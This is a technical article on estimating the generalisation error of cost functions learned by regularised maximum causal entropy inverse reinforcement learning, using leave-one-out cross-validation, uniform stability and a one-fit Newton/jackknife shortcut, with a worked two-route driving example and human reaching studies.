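# Leave-one-out and stability estimates of error for regularised inverse reinforcement learning

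## The learned cost function, its loss and the error to be estimated

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of an agent's behaviour to infer its reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation and so describes what the agent is trying to achieve. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two practical reasons for learning a reward function. People can often perform a task whose reward function they would struggle to write down, and a learned reward function tends to transfer to a new environment better than copied behaviour does. Their examples include a car merging onto a busy motorway, the routes that taxi drivers take, and a model helicopter that learned aerobatics from an expert operator's preferences over 24 features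 of flight. A cost function is a reward function with its sign flipped, so the expert minimises it instead of maximising it.

There are usually few recordings. A cost function fitted to ten recorded trips explains those ten about as well as it can, because the fitting procedure chose it for that. One way to estimate how well it would explain a new trip is to leave out one of the ten, refit on the other nine, and test the result on the missing one. Another is to prove that no single trip can change the fitted cost function's loss by much, which would mean that its performance on the recorded trips can't be very misleading. Both methods need an exact definition of "explains".

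### The expert's decision problem

The usual model of the expert's situation is a Markov decision process. At each of T time steps, the expert is in a state s and takes an action a, and the next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The data consist of n demonstrations, or trajectories, where each demonstration τ is one complete recorded sequence of states and actions.

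A feature map φ(s, a) turns each state and action into a list of numbers, such as speed or distance to the next car. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩, where the weight vector θ is unknown, and the cost is the negative of the reward. Because the reward is linear, the total reward along a demonstration τ is ⟨θ, φ(τ)⟩, where φ(τ) is the sum of the feature vectors over all its steps. We assume that φ(τ) always has norm at most B, for some constant B.

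Real experts are not perfectly consistent, so the model needs room for variation. The standard device is to suppose that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness: η times the causal entropy H(π), which adds up, over the time steps, the average entropy of the action choice given the current state. The number η is the entropy temperature. For η > 0 exactly one policy is best from every state, the soft-optimal policy, and backward recursion from the last step computes it:

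Q(s, a) = ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩ + average of V at the next state

V(s) = η log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/η)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/η)

V is zero after the last step. The recursion is ordinary dynamic programming with a smooth maximum over actions in place of the usual one. Every action gets some probability, better actions get more, and the policy approaches the deterministic optimum as η shrinks. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the nonzero probabilities matter because they let the model assign some probability to any set of demonstrations, including clumsy ones that no interesting reward function would make strictly optimal.

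### Two meanings of "regularised"

The word "regularised" does two separate jobs in this literature, and it's easy to read a paper about one while thinking of the other.

In *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) regularise the *policy* by subtracting a strongly convex function of the action probabilities from the reward. The familiar choice is negative Shannon entropy, which gives the bonus above. They also cover Tsallis entropy, a generalisation with an extra parameter. The term is meant to avoid a degenerate solution in which a constant reward makes every policy optimal and therefore explains every expert. With an entropy bonus, the only optimal policy under a constant reward is uniformly random, so that reward explains only an expert who acts uniformly at random.

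The other meaning of regularisation is a penalty on the *cost function*, which serves a statistical purpose. Ho and Ermon (2016) use both kinds in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, calling them the cost regulariser and the policy regulariser. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates their inverse problem as a single formula that contains both a convex function ψ(c) of the cost and the causal entropy. *Scenario Generalization of Data-driven Imitation Models in Crowd Simulation* (2019) explains that ψ is included to reduce the overfitting that comes from a finite dataset.

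The penalty here is the plainest version of ψ, namely (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the weights of a linear cost function, with penalty strength λ. So η controls how random the modelled expert is, and λ controls how large the learned weights can get. Turning up one is no substitute for turning up the other, as the ten trips below will show. (The symbols are a trap for anyone going back to the sources. Ho and Ermon's λ weights the entropy, and other authors write β for the temperature, whereas β here is a stability constant.)

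### The loss and the fit

Let J⋆(θ) be the best entropy-regularised return available under weights θ:

J⋆(θ) = max over π of { average of ⟨θ, φ(τ)⟩ under π + η H(π) }

The loss of θ on a demonstration τ is the amount by which the demonstration's own return falls short of that:

ℓ(θ; τ) = J⋆(θ) − ⟨θ, φ(τ)⟩

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses this trajectory loss. Minimising its average is the problem underlying both maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and Ho and Ermon's adversarial method. A candidate θ has a high loss if some other policy would have earned much more than the expert did. The choice θ = 0 is always available and explains nothing. It makes every demonstration's loss equal to η times the largest possible entropy, which is a useful baseline for judging a fit.

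Write φ̂ for the average of φ(τ) over the n demonstrations. The fitted weights θ̂ minimise the average loss plus the penalty:

J⋆(θ) − ⟨θ, φ̂⟩ + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The data enter only through φ̂. J⋆ is a maximum of functions that are linear in θ, so it is convex, and adding the squared norm makes the objective strictly convex, with exactly one minimiser. Without this penalty, there may be many minimisers or none. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead confine θ to a ball of fixed radius and assume that the loss curves upward in every direction. Their guarantees are therefore for a related estimator and don't automatically carry over to this one.

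To find the minimiser, differentiate. The slope of J⋆ at θ is the average feature total of the soft-optimal policy for θ, since a small change in θ affects the maximum only through the policy that currently attains it (the change in the policy itself has no first-order effect). Call the soft-optimal policy for the fitted weights π̂, and its average feature total φ(π̂). Setting the gradient to zero gives

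λθ̂ = φ̂ − φ(π̂)

With λ = 0 this is the classical condition that the learned policy should reproduce the expert's average features exactly. Gleave and Toyer explain that if the true reward is linear in the same features, a policy that matches the expert's expected features earns the expert's expected reward, whatever the true weights are. But φ̂ is an average over a few demonstrations, so matching it exactly means matching its sampling noise too. With a positive λ, the policy's average features differ from φ̂ by exactly λθ̂. Both averages on the right of the equation have norm at most B, so ‖θ̂‖ can't exceed 2B/λ.

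The same fit looks different from the policy's side. Swapping the order of the minimum over θ and the maximum over π (legitimate here, because the problem is concave in the state–action frequencies that a policy produces) and solving for θ first leaves a problem with no cost function in it. Maximise

η H(π) − ‖φ(π) − φ̂‖² / (2λ)

So the fitted policy is the most random one that stays reasonably close to the expert's average features, and 1/(2λ) sets the penalty for deviating from them. This is a special case of the general form that *Matching Multiple Experts* quotes from Ho and Ermon, in which the conjugate of ψ measures the mismatch between learner and expert.

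If the dynamics are deterministic, including the starting state, ℓ(θ; τ) equals η times the negative log-probability of the demonstrated actions under the soft-optimal policy. If chance plays a part in the transitions, the two differ by a luck term, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write as a sum over time steps of V at the state that came next minus the average of V over the states that could have come next. The log-likelihood scores only the expert's choices, while ℓ also goes down when the expert was lucky and up when the expert was unlucky. A lucky enough demonstration can have a negative loss, because its return exceeds the best attainable average. Luck averages out over the expert's true distribution, so the *expected* loss is η times the expected negative log-likelihood under any dynamics, and differences in it track the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert. In a finite sample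 the luck does not cancel. Gleave and Toyer note the same problem in their derivation and call the equivalence a reasonable approximation for large enough datasets.

The likelihood leaves luck out, but the negative log-likelihood can fail to be convex in the weights, and the argument that derives stability from a penalty relies on convexity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps, two states, two actions, one random transition and a single demonstration. The negative log-likelihood is about 1.29 at one pair of weights, about 1.48 at another and about 1.64 at the midpoint between them, while a convex function is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Their loss ℓ is convex under any dynamics.

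### Two routes, ten demonstrations

We can compute all of this by hand in a small example. On each trip, a driver makes one choice between two routes, the motorway with feature +1 and another route with feature −1. There is one starting state and no randomness after the choice, so this is a deterministic case and the loss is a true negative log-likelihood. The feature total of any demonstration is ±1, so B = 1. The driver took the motorway in eight of ten recorded demonstrations. We use η = 1 and λ = 0.1.

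For a single weight θ, the soft-optimal policy takes the +1 route with probability e^θ/(e^θ + e^(−θ)). Its average feature is tanh θ, and J⋆(θ) = log(e^θ + e^(−θ)). The expert's average feature in the sample is φ̂ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The optimality condition becomes

0.1θ + tanh θ = 0.6

with solution θ̂ ≈ 0.604. The fitted policy takes the +1 route about 77% of the time, against 80% in the data. Its average feature is about 0.540, which misses 0.6 by 0.060, and that is λθ̂ as promised.

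A demonstration on the +1 route has loss 0.262 and one on the −1 route has loss 1.469. Averaging eight of the first and two of the second gives a training loss of about 0.503. Setting θ = 0 gives a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693 on every trip, and the fit with no penalty (θ ≈ 0.693, which reproduces the 80% exactly) has training loss 0.500. The penalty therefore raises the loss on the recorded data by only about 0.003.

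The penalty matters much more if all ten trips had used the +1 route. Then φ̂ = 1, no finite θ satisfies tanh θ = 1, and the unpenalised weight grows without bound while η stays at 1. The entropy bonus does not prevent this. With λ = 0.1 the weight stops at about 1.32, and the fitted policy still gives the −1 route a probability of about 7%, which seems reasonable after ten trips.

### The error on new demonstrations

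Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, set out the error measures for supervised learning, where the data are pairs of an input and a label. They carry over once a whole demonstration takes the place of a labelled pair. The unit has to be the whole demonstration, since the steps inside one depend on each other, and the theory needs the data points to be independent draws from one source. (Ten trips by a driver who is still learning the roads would break that assumption.)

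The training loss is the average loss of θ̂ on the demonstrations used to fit it:

L̂(θ̂) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ̂; τᵢ) = J⋆(θ̂) − ⟨θ̂, φ̂⟩

The expected loss L(θ̂) is the average loss of the same θ̂ on a new demonstration from the same expert. Write φ_E for the expert's true average feature total, the value φ̂ would settle on with unlimited data. Then

L(θ̂) = J⋆(θ̂) − ⟨θ̂, φ_E⟩

Subtract one from the other and J⋆ cancels:

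L(θ̂) − L̂(θ̂) = ⟨θ̂, φ̂ − φ_E⟩

This is exact, and the only condition on the dynamics is that J⋆ is the correct maximum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the same fact in their proof, where the training loss appears as the expected loss plus a term linear in θ. All the difficulty of planning is in J⋆, which cancels, so the gap between the training and expected loss is just the sampling error in an average, weighted by θ̂. In most learning problems this gap is a complicated function of the fitted model.

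In the two-route example the gap is 0.604 × (0.6 − φ_E), and its size depends on how the driver really behaves:

| True share of trips on the +1 route | φ_E | Gap | Expected loss of θ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | −0.121 | 0.382 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.503 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.121 | 0.624 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.241 | 0.745 |

In the last row, at 60%, the fitted cost function has a higher loss on new trips than θ = 0, which ignores the data and has loss 0.693. This case is plausible, because a driver who takes the +1 route six times in ten will take it on eight or more of ten trips in about one sample in six.

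The gap can have either sign in a given sample, but its average is non-negative. If θ̂ were fixed before seeing the data, the average gap would be zero, because φ̂ equals φ_E on average. But the fitted θ̂ depends on φ̂. Let θ̄ be the weights the same procedure would return if given φ_E instead of φ̂. The gap is the sum of ⟨θ̄, φ̂ − φ_E⟩, which averages to zero, and ⟨θ̂ − θ̄, φ̂ − φ_E⟩, which is non-negative in every sample by convexity. Training loss is therefore optimistic on average.

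Nobody can simply evaluate the identity, since φ_E is the thing the analyst doesn't have. The leave-one-out error gets round this by using each demonstration as a small fresh sample. Let θ̂₋ᵢ be the weights fitted, with the same λ, to all the demonstrations except τᵢ. Then

leave-one-out error = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ̂₋ᵢ; τᵢ)

Each term evaluates a cost function on a demonstration that was not used to fit it. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that the average of the leave-one-out estimate over possible datasets equals the average expected loss of a fit to n − 1 demonstrations. The estimate is called "almost" unbiased because it is unbiased for a fit to n − 1 demonstrations rather than n. Their proof requires independent draws and a fitting procedure whose result does not depend on the order of the data. The second condition holds here because θ̂ depends on the data only through an average.

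Being right on average says little about a single dataset of ten trips. For that, Bousquet and Elisseeff use uniform stability. A fitting procedure has uniform stability β if, for every possible dataset of size n, every demonstration τᵢ removed from it, and every demonstration τ used as a test,

|ℓ(θ̂; τ) − ℓ(θ̂₋ᵢ; τ)| ≤ β

This requirement is strict because it must hold for every dataset, however unusual, and for test demonstrations that the expert might never produce. It is the strongest of the several notions of stability in Bousquet and Elisseeff's paper, and it supports the tightest bounds. They call a procedure "stable" only if its β shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a condition that the present fit meets because of its quadratic penalty. They also assume that the loss is non-negative. This holds for the two routes, where every loss is a negative log-probability, but it can fail when luck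 can improve an expert's outcome.

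## Computing the leave-one-out error

*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) traces the practice of testing fitted formulas on fresh data to Larson, who noted in 1931 that people mostly use a regression equation on data other than those that produced it. Lei credits Mosteller and Tukey (1968) with an early clear formulation of leaving out one observation at a time, while *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) credits Lachenbruch and Mickey (1968). Deciding what counts as one item to leave out takes the most judgement.

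### What to leave out

A demonstration is a sequence of state–action pairs, and leaving out one pair at a time gives a misleading estimate of error because the pairs within a demonstration depend on each other. A driver who is on the motorway at one second is almost certainly there at the next, and a driver who is in a hurry stays in a hurry for the whole trip. If we remove one second and refit, the seconds on either side remain in the training data and carry nearly the same information. The held-out loss is then close to the training loss, however badly the cost function would do on a new trip.

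We want a held-out loss because the model may be wrong, so we can't rely on its assumption that each action is a separate random draw given the state. If the model were exactly right, and the state included everything relevant, little dependence between steps would remain. A single step also has no loss of its own, because ℓ compares the feature total of a whole demonstration with J⋆.

Ghosh, Stephenson and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Cross-Validation for Structured Models*, distinguish two kinds of cross-validation. Leave-structure-out removes a complete record, such as one individual's gene-expression profile, and checks how well the other individuals' profiles predict it. Leave-within-structure-out removes points from inside a connected record, such as a few census tracts from a city's crime map. This tests how well a model fills gaps in a partly observed record, which is a legitimate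 task but a different one from predicting a new record. In their models, complete records are independent of each other, so the fitting objective is a sum with one term per record, but it does not separate in this way over the points inside a record.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the complete record is the demonstration, and sometimes there is only one. An analyst with one long recording of one expert has no second recording to leave out, and so has to cut the recording into blocks and accept that neighbouring blocks are dependent. Ghosh and colleagues use a dataset with the same limitation, a single series of 50,400 traffic counts from a freeway near a Los Angeles baseball stadium.

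The item left out can also be larger than a demonstration. A good rule is to leave out whatever will be new when somebody uses the cost function. That means one trip if the function has to predict the same driver's next trip, all of one driver's trips if it has to predict a driver who isn't in the data, and all the trips in one city if it has to work in a new city.

### Held-out trials and unseen people

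Two studies of human arm movement show how much this choice matters. Both use recordings that Berret and colleagues made of seated people pointing at a vertical bar. The subjects could move only the shoulder and elbow, and made 20 movements from each of five starting postures. The cost function is a weighted sum of seven candidate terms, including joint acceleration, energy and the rate of change of joint torque.

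Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, randomly picked ten of one person's 20 trials for each posture and fitted weights to them. The weights either stayed constant throughout the movement or took a different value in each of six or eight time windows. The researchers then computed the movement that minimises the fitted cost and compared it with the ten training trials, the same person's other ten trials, and 20 trials by a second person. This table gives the root-mean-square joint-angle error in degrees, averaged over the five postures.

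| Weights per posture | Training trials | Held-out trials | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (constant) | 10.41 | 10.88 | 11.45 |
| 42 (six windows) | 6.43 | 7.71 | 7.87 |
| 56 (eight windows) | 5.60 | 7.02 | 8.19 |

The gap between training and held-out error grows with the number of weights, from about 0.5 degrees to 1.3 and then 1.4. Letting the weights vary over time still reduces the held-out error by more than a third. Going from six windows to eight lowers the error on the first person's new trials but slightly raises it for the second person. A difference of 0.3 degrees on one person may well be noise, but we would expect it if the extra weights partly describe the first person's habits.

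The averages also hide how erratic a single random split can be. For the first posture with constant weights, the error was 13.3 degrees on the training trials and only 7.6 on the held-out ones. For the third posture with eight windows, it was 7.3 degrees on the training trials and 13.6 on the held-out ones. Leaving out one trial at a time would have tested on all 20 trials and removed the luck of the split, but it would have required 20 fits per posture instead of one. It would not have helped with the second person, because 20 trials by one newcomer are still a sample of one person, and Mehrdad and colleagues urge caution on this point.

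In the follow-up, *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) fitted cost functions to data from 15 subjects at three levels of generality: one per person and posture (three trials each), one per person (five trials, one from each posture), and one for everybody (75 trials, five from each person). The cost functions for each person and posture had an average error of 9.59 degrees, compared with 15.44 for fixed weights from Berret and colleagues' earlier method. The reported error for the single shared cost function was 11.17 degrees, 27.65% lower than the same baseline.

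I doubt that last figure. The overall row in the table for the shared cost function is identical to the fifth posture's row in the table for the person-specific fits, so it looks like a copying error. The five posture rows for the shared cost function average about 12.5 degrees, which would make the improvement roughly a fifth, still substantial for one cost function used for 15 people.

The shared fit used trials from all 15 people, so its error measures how well it predicts further movements by those same people. Estimating its error on a new person would have required leaving out each person's trials in turn and refitting on the other 70, which takes 15 fits.

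(Neither study reports the loss ℓ, and a joint-angle error can't be converted into one. Their squared-norm penalty also does a different job from λ: it applies to each *update* of the weights, with a strength of 10⁻¹⁰ in the first study and 10⁻⁹ in the second, so it puts no direct limit on the size of the final weights.)

### Why the average comes out right for n − 1 demonstrations

The leave-one-out error is an unbiased estimate of the error of a fit to n − 1 demonstrations if the demonstrations are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable.

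Swapping τᵢ with the last demonstration τₙ does not change the joint distribution of the demonstrations, and the fit does not depend on their order. The term ℓ(θ̂₋ᵢ; τᵢ) therefore has the same expected value as ℓ(θ̂₋ₙ; τₙ), the loss on the last demonstration of a cost function fitted to the first n − 1. Since this holds for all n terms, their mean also has this expected value. If the demonstrations are drawn independently, it equals the expected loss on a new demonstration of a cost function fitted to n − 1 demonstrations.

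*Span error bound for weighted SVM with applications in hyperparameter selection* (2018) credits this theorem to Luntz and Brailovsky (1969) and to Vapnik (1998). *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) states it for n + 1 examples, where the leave-one-out error is exactly unbiased for a fit to n. The bias for a fit to all n is therefore the difference between the average expected losses at n − 1 and at n, and *Theoretical analysis of cross-validation for estimating the risk of the k-Nearest Neighbor* (2015) gives it in this form. One more demonstration usually lowers the expected loss, so the leave-one-out error is usually slightly pessimistic.

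The proof treats the whole fitting procedure as a single operation, so each refit has to repeat all of it. If the analyst dropped or rescaled features after looking at all ten trips, the left-out trip has already influenced the fit. The theorem also requires the items to be exchangeable. When several people contribute several trips each, a stranger's trip isn't exchangeable with the recorded trips, because the training data contain no other trips by that person. The people may still be exchangeable with each other, in which case the theorem applies with n as the number of people.

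### The ten trips, refitted

In the two-route example, eight of ten trips took the +1 route, and we set η = 1 and λ = 0.1. Trips on the same route are interchangeable, so we need only two refits.

Without one of the +1 trips, the average feature drops from 0.6 to 5/9 ≈ 0.556. The fitted weight falls from 0.604 to about 0.550, and the loss on the missing trip is 0.287, compared with 0.262 under the full fit. Without one of the −1 trips, the average feature rises to 7/9 ≈ 0.778, the weight rises to about 0.853, and the loss on the missing trip is 1.873 instead of 1.469. The leave-one-out error is

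0.8 × 0.287 + 0.2 × 1.873 ≈ 0.604

and the training loss was 0.503. About four fifths of the difference comes from the two −1 trips, because each of them is half of all the evidence that the driver ever goes that way.

The leave-one-out error depends on what we count as one item. Suppose the recorder had logged each trip as ten identical rows, and we left out one row at a time. The average feature would still be 0.6, so the fit would not change. But nine copies of each left-out row would remain in the training data, and the leave-one-out error would fall to 0.511. Nearly all of the correction would disappear, even though the copies add no information about the driver.

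Suppose instead that the ten trips came from five drivers who made two trips each, and that four of them always took the +1 route while the fifth always took the other. Leaving out one driver at a time gives 0.800, which is worse than the 0.693 that θ = 0 achieves without any data. The same ten recordings and the same fitted weight therefore give 0.511, 0.604 or 0.800, depending on whether we leave out a row, a trip or a driver at a time. The last figure is the relevant one for predicting a sixth driver, though it is a rough estimate with only five drivers.

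Going back to a single driver, how good an estimate is 0.604? If the driver really takes the +1 route on 80% of trips, the expected loss of this fit is 0.503, and the leave-one-out error is too high by 0.1. The theorem promises only that such errors cancel over all the samples that might have turned up. The example is small enough to list them. For a driver whose true share is 80%:

| +1 trips out of ten | Probability | Training loss | Leave-one-out error | Expected loss |
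|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.598 |
| 9 | 26.8% | 0.334 | 0.422 | 0.512 |
| 8 | 30.2% | 0.503 | 0.604 | 0.503 |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0.612 | 0.717 | 0.536 |
| 6 | 8.8% | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.600 |
| 5 or fewer | 3.3% | 0.687 | 0.794 | 0.723 |
| Average | | 0.454 | 0.542 | 0.538 |

Repeating the calculation for nine trips gives an average expected loss of 0.542, which equals the leave-one-out average, as it must by the theorem. Using one fewer demonstration raises the average expected loss by only 0.004. Training loss underestimates expected loss by 0.084 on average.

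The individual rows are much less reassuring, because the leave-one-out error ranges from 0.068 to about 0.8 while the expected loss stays between 0.50 and 0.60 in all but the rarest samples. The worst case is the first row, where all ten trips took the same route. Removing one trip doesn't change the fit, so the leave-one-out error equals the training loss and differs from the expected loss by more than 0.5. Refitting can't provide evidence about a route the driver never took during the recording. With so few demonstrations, the estimate needs a confidence interval, and a naive one would be invalid because any two refits share most of their data.

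### A shortcut that needs one fit

Exact refitting was easy here because J⋆ has a formula. In general, every evaluation of J⋆ or its gradient requires running a planner, which carries out the backward recursion over all states and time steps. The leave-one-out error requires n refits, each of which takes many such runs.

We can avoid most of this work because the data enter the fit only through φ̂. The fitted weights solve ∇J⋆(θ) + λθ = φ̂, where ∇J⋆ is the gradient of J⋆. Leaving out τᵢ changes only the right-hand side, which becomes φ̂ + (φ̂ − φ(τᵢ))/(n − 1). For a small change, we can replace the left-hand side by its linear approximation around θ̂. Let H be the Hessian of J⋆ at θ̂, the matrix of its second derivatives, and let I be the identity matrix. Then

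θ̂₋ᵢ ≈ θ̂ + (H + λI)⁻¹ (φ̂ − φ(τᵢ)) / (n − 1)

This is a version of the infinitesimal jackknife, an old statistical method that Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2020) revived for machine learning in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*. They give each data point a weight, differentiate the fit with respect to the weights, and use the derivative to predict what happens when one weight drops to zero. The pure infinitesimal jackknife has n where the formula above has n − 1. With n − 1, the formula is exactly one step of Newton's method on the refitting problem, starting from θ̂. For most models the jackknife and the Newton step are different approximations, because Newton's method needs a new Hessian for each left-out point. Here the Hessian is the same whichever demonstration is left out, so only one matrix is needed.

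For the ten trips, H = 1 − tanh²(0.604) ≈ 0.709. The shortcut gives a weight of 0.549 when a +1 trip is left out (the exact value is 0.550) and 0.823 when a −1 trip is left out (the exact value is 0.853). The linear approximation is less accurate when leaving out a trip changes the weight more.

If we only want the average, we can go further and do without the individual refits. The gradient of ℓ(θ; τᵢ) at θ̂ is φ(π̂) − φ(τᵢ), and the optimality condition turns this into φ̂ − φ(τᵢ) − λθ̂. To first order, the loss on the left-out demonstration changes by the inner product of this gradient with the shift in the weights. When we average over i, the term with λθ̂ vanishes because the deviations φ̂ − φ(τᵢ) sum to zero. The remaining terms add up to a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

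leave-one-out error ≈ training loss + tr(S (H + λI)⁻¹) / n

S is the sample covariance matrix of the feature totals, with n − 1 in the denominator. In the example S ≈ 0.711, so the correction is 0.711/(0.809 × 10) ≈ 0.088 and the estimate is 0.591, compared with an exact value of 0.604. Evaluating the true loss at the approximate weights raises the estimate to 0.595, but requires another planner run for each demonstration.

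The correction can also be understood through the gap between expected and training loss, ⟨θ̂, φ̂ − φ_E⟩. The average gap comes entirely from the way θ̂ varies with the sampling noise in φ̂. To first order, θ̂ moves by (H + λI)⁻¹ times that noise. The covariance of the noise is the covariance of a single feature total divided by n, so the average gap is the same trace with the true covariance in place of S. The correction is large if demonstrations vary a lot in directions where the curvature of J⋆ and the penalty both constrain the weights only weakly.

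### The link to Takeuchi's criterion

The formula is familiar from statistics. Akaike's information criterion estimates a model's performance on new data by subtracting one from the log-likelihood for each fitted parameter. Takeuchi's criterion, from 1976, drops the assumption that the model is correct and replaces the parameter count with the trace of the product of two matrices, the covariance of the log-likelihood's gradient and the inverse of its average curvature. With deterministic dynamics, ℓ is η times a negative log-likelihood, and at λ = 0 the correction above is η/n times Takeuchi's trace.

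If the model is also correct, S is close to ηH and the trace is close to η times the number of weights, as in Akaike's criterion. A positive λ reduces the count, because a direction with curvature h counts as only h/(h + λ) of a weight. In the two-route example, the single weight counts as about 0.88 of a weight.

This simple counting fails when transitions are random. H reflects only the expert's choices, but the feature totals also vary with the random transitions, so even under a correct model S equals ηH plus the covariance from that extra variation. A correction of η/n per weight would then be too small, perhaps badly so in a very noisy environment. Using the measured covariance S avoids this problem. Lei makes a related argument for cross-validation in general, noting that it requires only a fitting procedure and a loss, while criteria like Akaike's often require a likelihood or a measure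 of the model's complexity.

### What it costs

Ghosh and colleagues compare the running times of exact and approximate cross-validation for their own models, where the slow operation is a sum over hidden variables instead of a call to a planner. The time for exact cross-validation is the product of four numbers: the time for that operation, the number of records, the number of optimisation steps in a fit, and the number of refits. Their approximation performs the operation about once per record, inverts one matrix, and then does some quick multiplications for each left-out set. Its running time is the total for these three parts and does not depend on the number of optimisation steps.

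In our setting, one planner run gives the gradient for all the demonstrations. Exact leave-one-out needs n refits, each with one planner run per optimisation step, so 100 demonstrations and 30 steps per refit take 3,000 planner runs for each value of λ. For the shortcut, most of the computation goes into H. One more backward sweep computes the expected future feature total from every state and action. H is the covariance of those totals over the action choice, averaged over the states that the fitted policy visits, summed over time steps and divided by η. The sweep carries one number per feature where the planner carried a single value, so with 24 features, as in the helicopter example, it takes about as much computation as 24 planner runs, plus the work of forming the matrix.

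The timings in Giordano and colleagues' paper show the same trade-off. On simulated logistic regression, their approximation was roughly ten times faster than exact leave-one-out. In a genomics problem with about 39,000 parameters, the initial fit took 42 seconds and the Hessian about 360. Exact cross-validation took about as long as the Hessian when there were few refits, and up to ten times as long when there were many. So for a small problem with a fast planner, it's better to refit exactly. For intermediate cases, one can start each refit from the approximate solution, which should leave only a few optimisation steps.

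### Conditions and error rates

Giordano and colleagues bound the error in the approximate weights. They assume that the gradients are smooth, the Hessian is invertible with a bounded inverse, the gradients and Hessians have bounded mean squares, and the Hessian changes at a limited rate near the fit. If leaving out a point changes the average gradient and the average Hessian by at most δ, the error in the weights is at most a constant times δ². This gives an error of order 1/n² if the individual gradients are bounded, and 1/n at worst if they aren't.

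The present problem falls in the better case. Feature totals have norm at most B, so each demonstration's gradient is bounded. J⋆ is smooth as long as η > 0, and the penalty keeps the smallest eigenvalue of H + λI at λ or above. Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020), in *Approximate Cross-validation*, work under similar conditions on curvature and smoothness, and bound the error in the leave-one-out *loss* directly. It's also of order 1/n², and their bound holds simultaneously for a whole range of λ, which matters to anyone using the estimate to choose λ. They don't need the weights to lie in a bounded set. (Their refits keep dividing the total loss by n after removing a point, which amounts to raising λ by a factor of n/(n − 1). For the ten trips this changes the exact answer from 0.604 to 0.602.)

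The correction is of order 1/n, so an error of order 1/n² becomes unimportant fairly fast as n grows. For ten trips, the averaged formula was off by 0.013. For 100 trips in the same proportions, it would be off by about 0.0001, compared with a correction of 0.008.

If L is the fastest rate at which H can change with θ, a direct calculation bounds the error in the approximate weights by 2LB²/(λ³(n − 1)²). For the ten trips, this bound is 19, while the actual error is at most 0.03. The bound is too loose to be useful for a small dataset, but the λ³ in its denominator is a reason to expect larger errors when λ is small.

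### Where the shortcut fails

Problems arise when λ is small and a single demonstration provides most of the evidence about a weight. Suppose the driver took the +1 route on nine trips out of ten. With the one exception left out, all the remaining trips took the +1 route, and only the penalty keeps the weight finite.

| +1 trips | λ | Training loss | Shortcut | Exact leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
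| 8 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.503 | 0.591 | 0.604 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.334 | 0.401 | 0.422 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.01 | 0.325 | 0.429 | 0.560 |
| 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.436 | infinite |

In the last row, the exact refit assigns probability zero to the −1 route, which the driver took on the held-out trip. The shortcut gives 0.436, which looks harmless, because it uses the curvature at θ̂, which was fitted with that exceptional trip included.

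The shortcut underestimates the exact leave-one-out error in every row. Giordano and colleagues also found that their approximation was consistently below the exact error in simulations over 50 random datasets, though the difference between the two was small compared with the improvement both made on the training error. A sensible precaution is to compute (φ̂ − φ(τᵢ))ᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹(φ̂ − φ(τᵢ)) for each demonstration and refit exactly for the few with the largest values. In the third row, refitting exactly for the exceptional trip and using approximate weights for the other nine gives 0.561.

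Leaving out a larger item changes the fit more, so the approximation is also less accurate in that case. For the five drivers with two trips each, the same formula applies if we replace feature totals with each driver's average and n with the number of drivers. It gives 0.701, well below the exact value of 0.800 and only just above the 0.693 of a cost function that ignores the data.

Non-smooth penalties cause a different failure. The ℓ1 penalty, a popular alternative to the squared norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it sets many weights exactly to zero. The derivative of a zero weight is usually zero, so the obvious extension of the shortcut leaves it at zero, while a real refit might make it nonzero. Wilson and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which the shortcut's error is of order 1/n, as large as the correction itself. They also tested ℓ1-penalised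 logistic regression with 150 data points and 151 parameters. The extended approximations matched exact cross-validation when λ was large. As λ shrank, the infinitesimal jackknife became extremely inaccurate, and even the Newton version eventually had relative errors above 100%.

To fix this, they approximate only the loss and keep the penalty exact, which requires solving a small penalised problem for each left-out point. This restores the 1/n² rate. On three biological datasets, the method ran 14 to 27 times faster than exact cross-validation, with relative errors below 2%. The relative error still depended on curvature, however, and rose to about 14% when they halved λ on one of these datasets.

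The entropy temperature has a similar effect. As η approaches zero, the soft maximum in the planner becomes an ordinary maximum, and J⋆ becomes piecewise linear. Its Hessian is then zero almost everywhere and the best policy jumps at the kinks, so a derivative at θ̂ gives no information about a refit on the other side of a kink.

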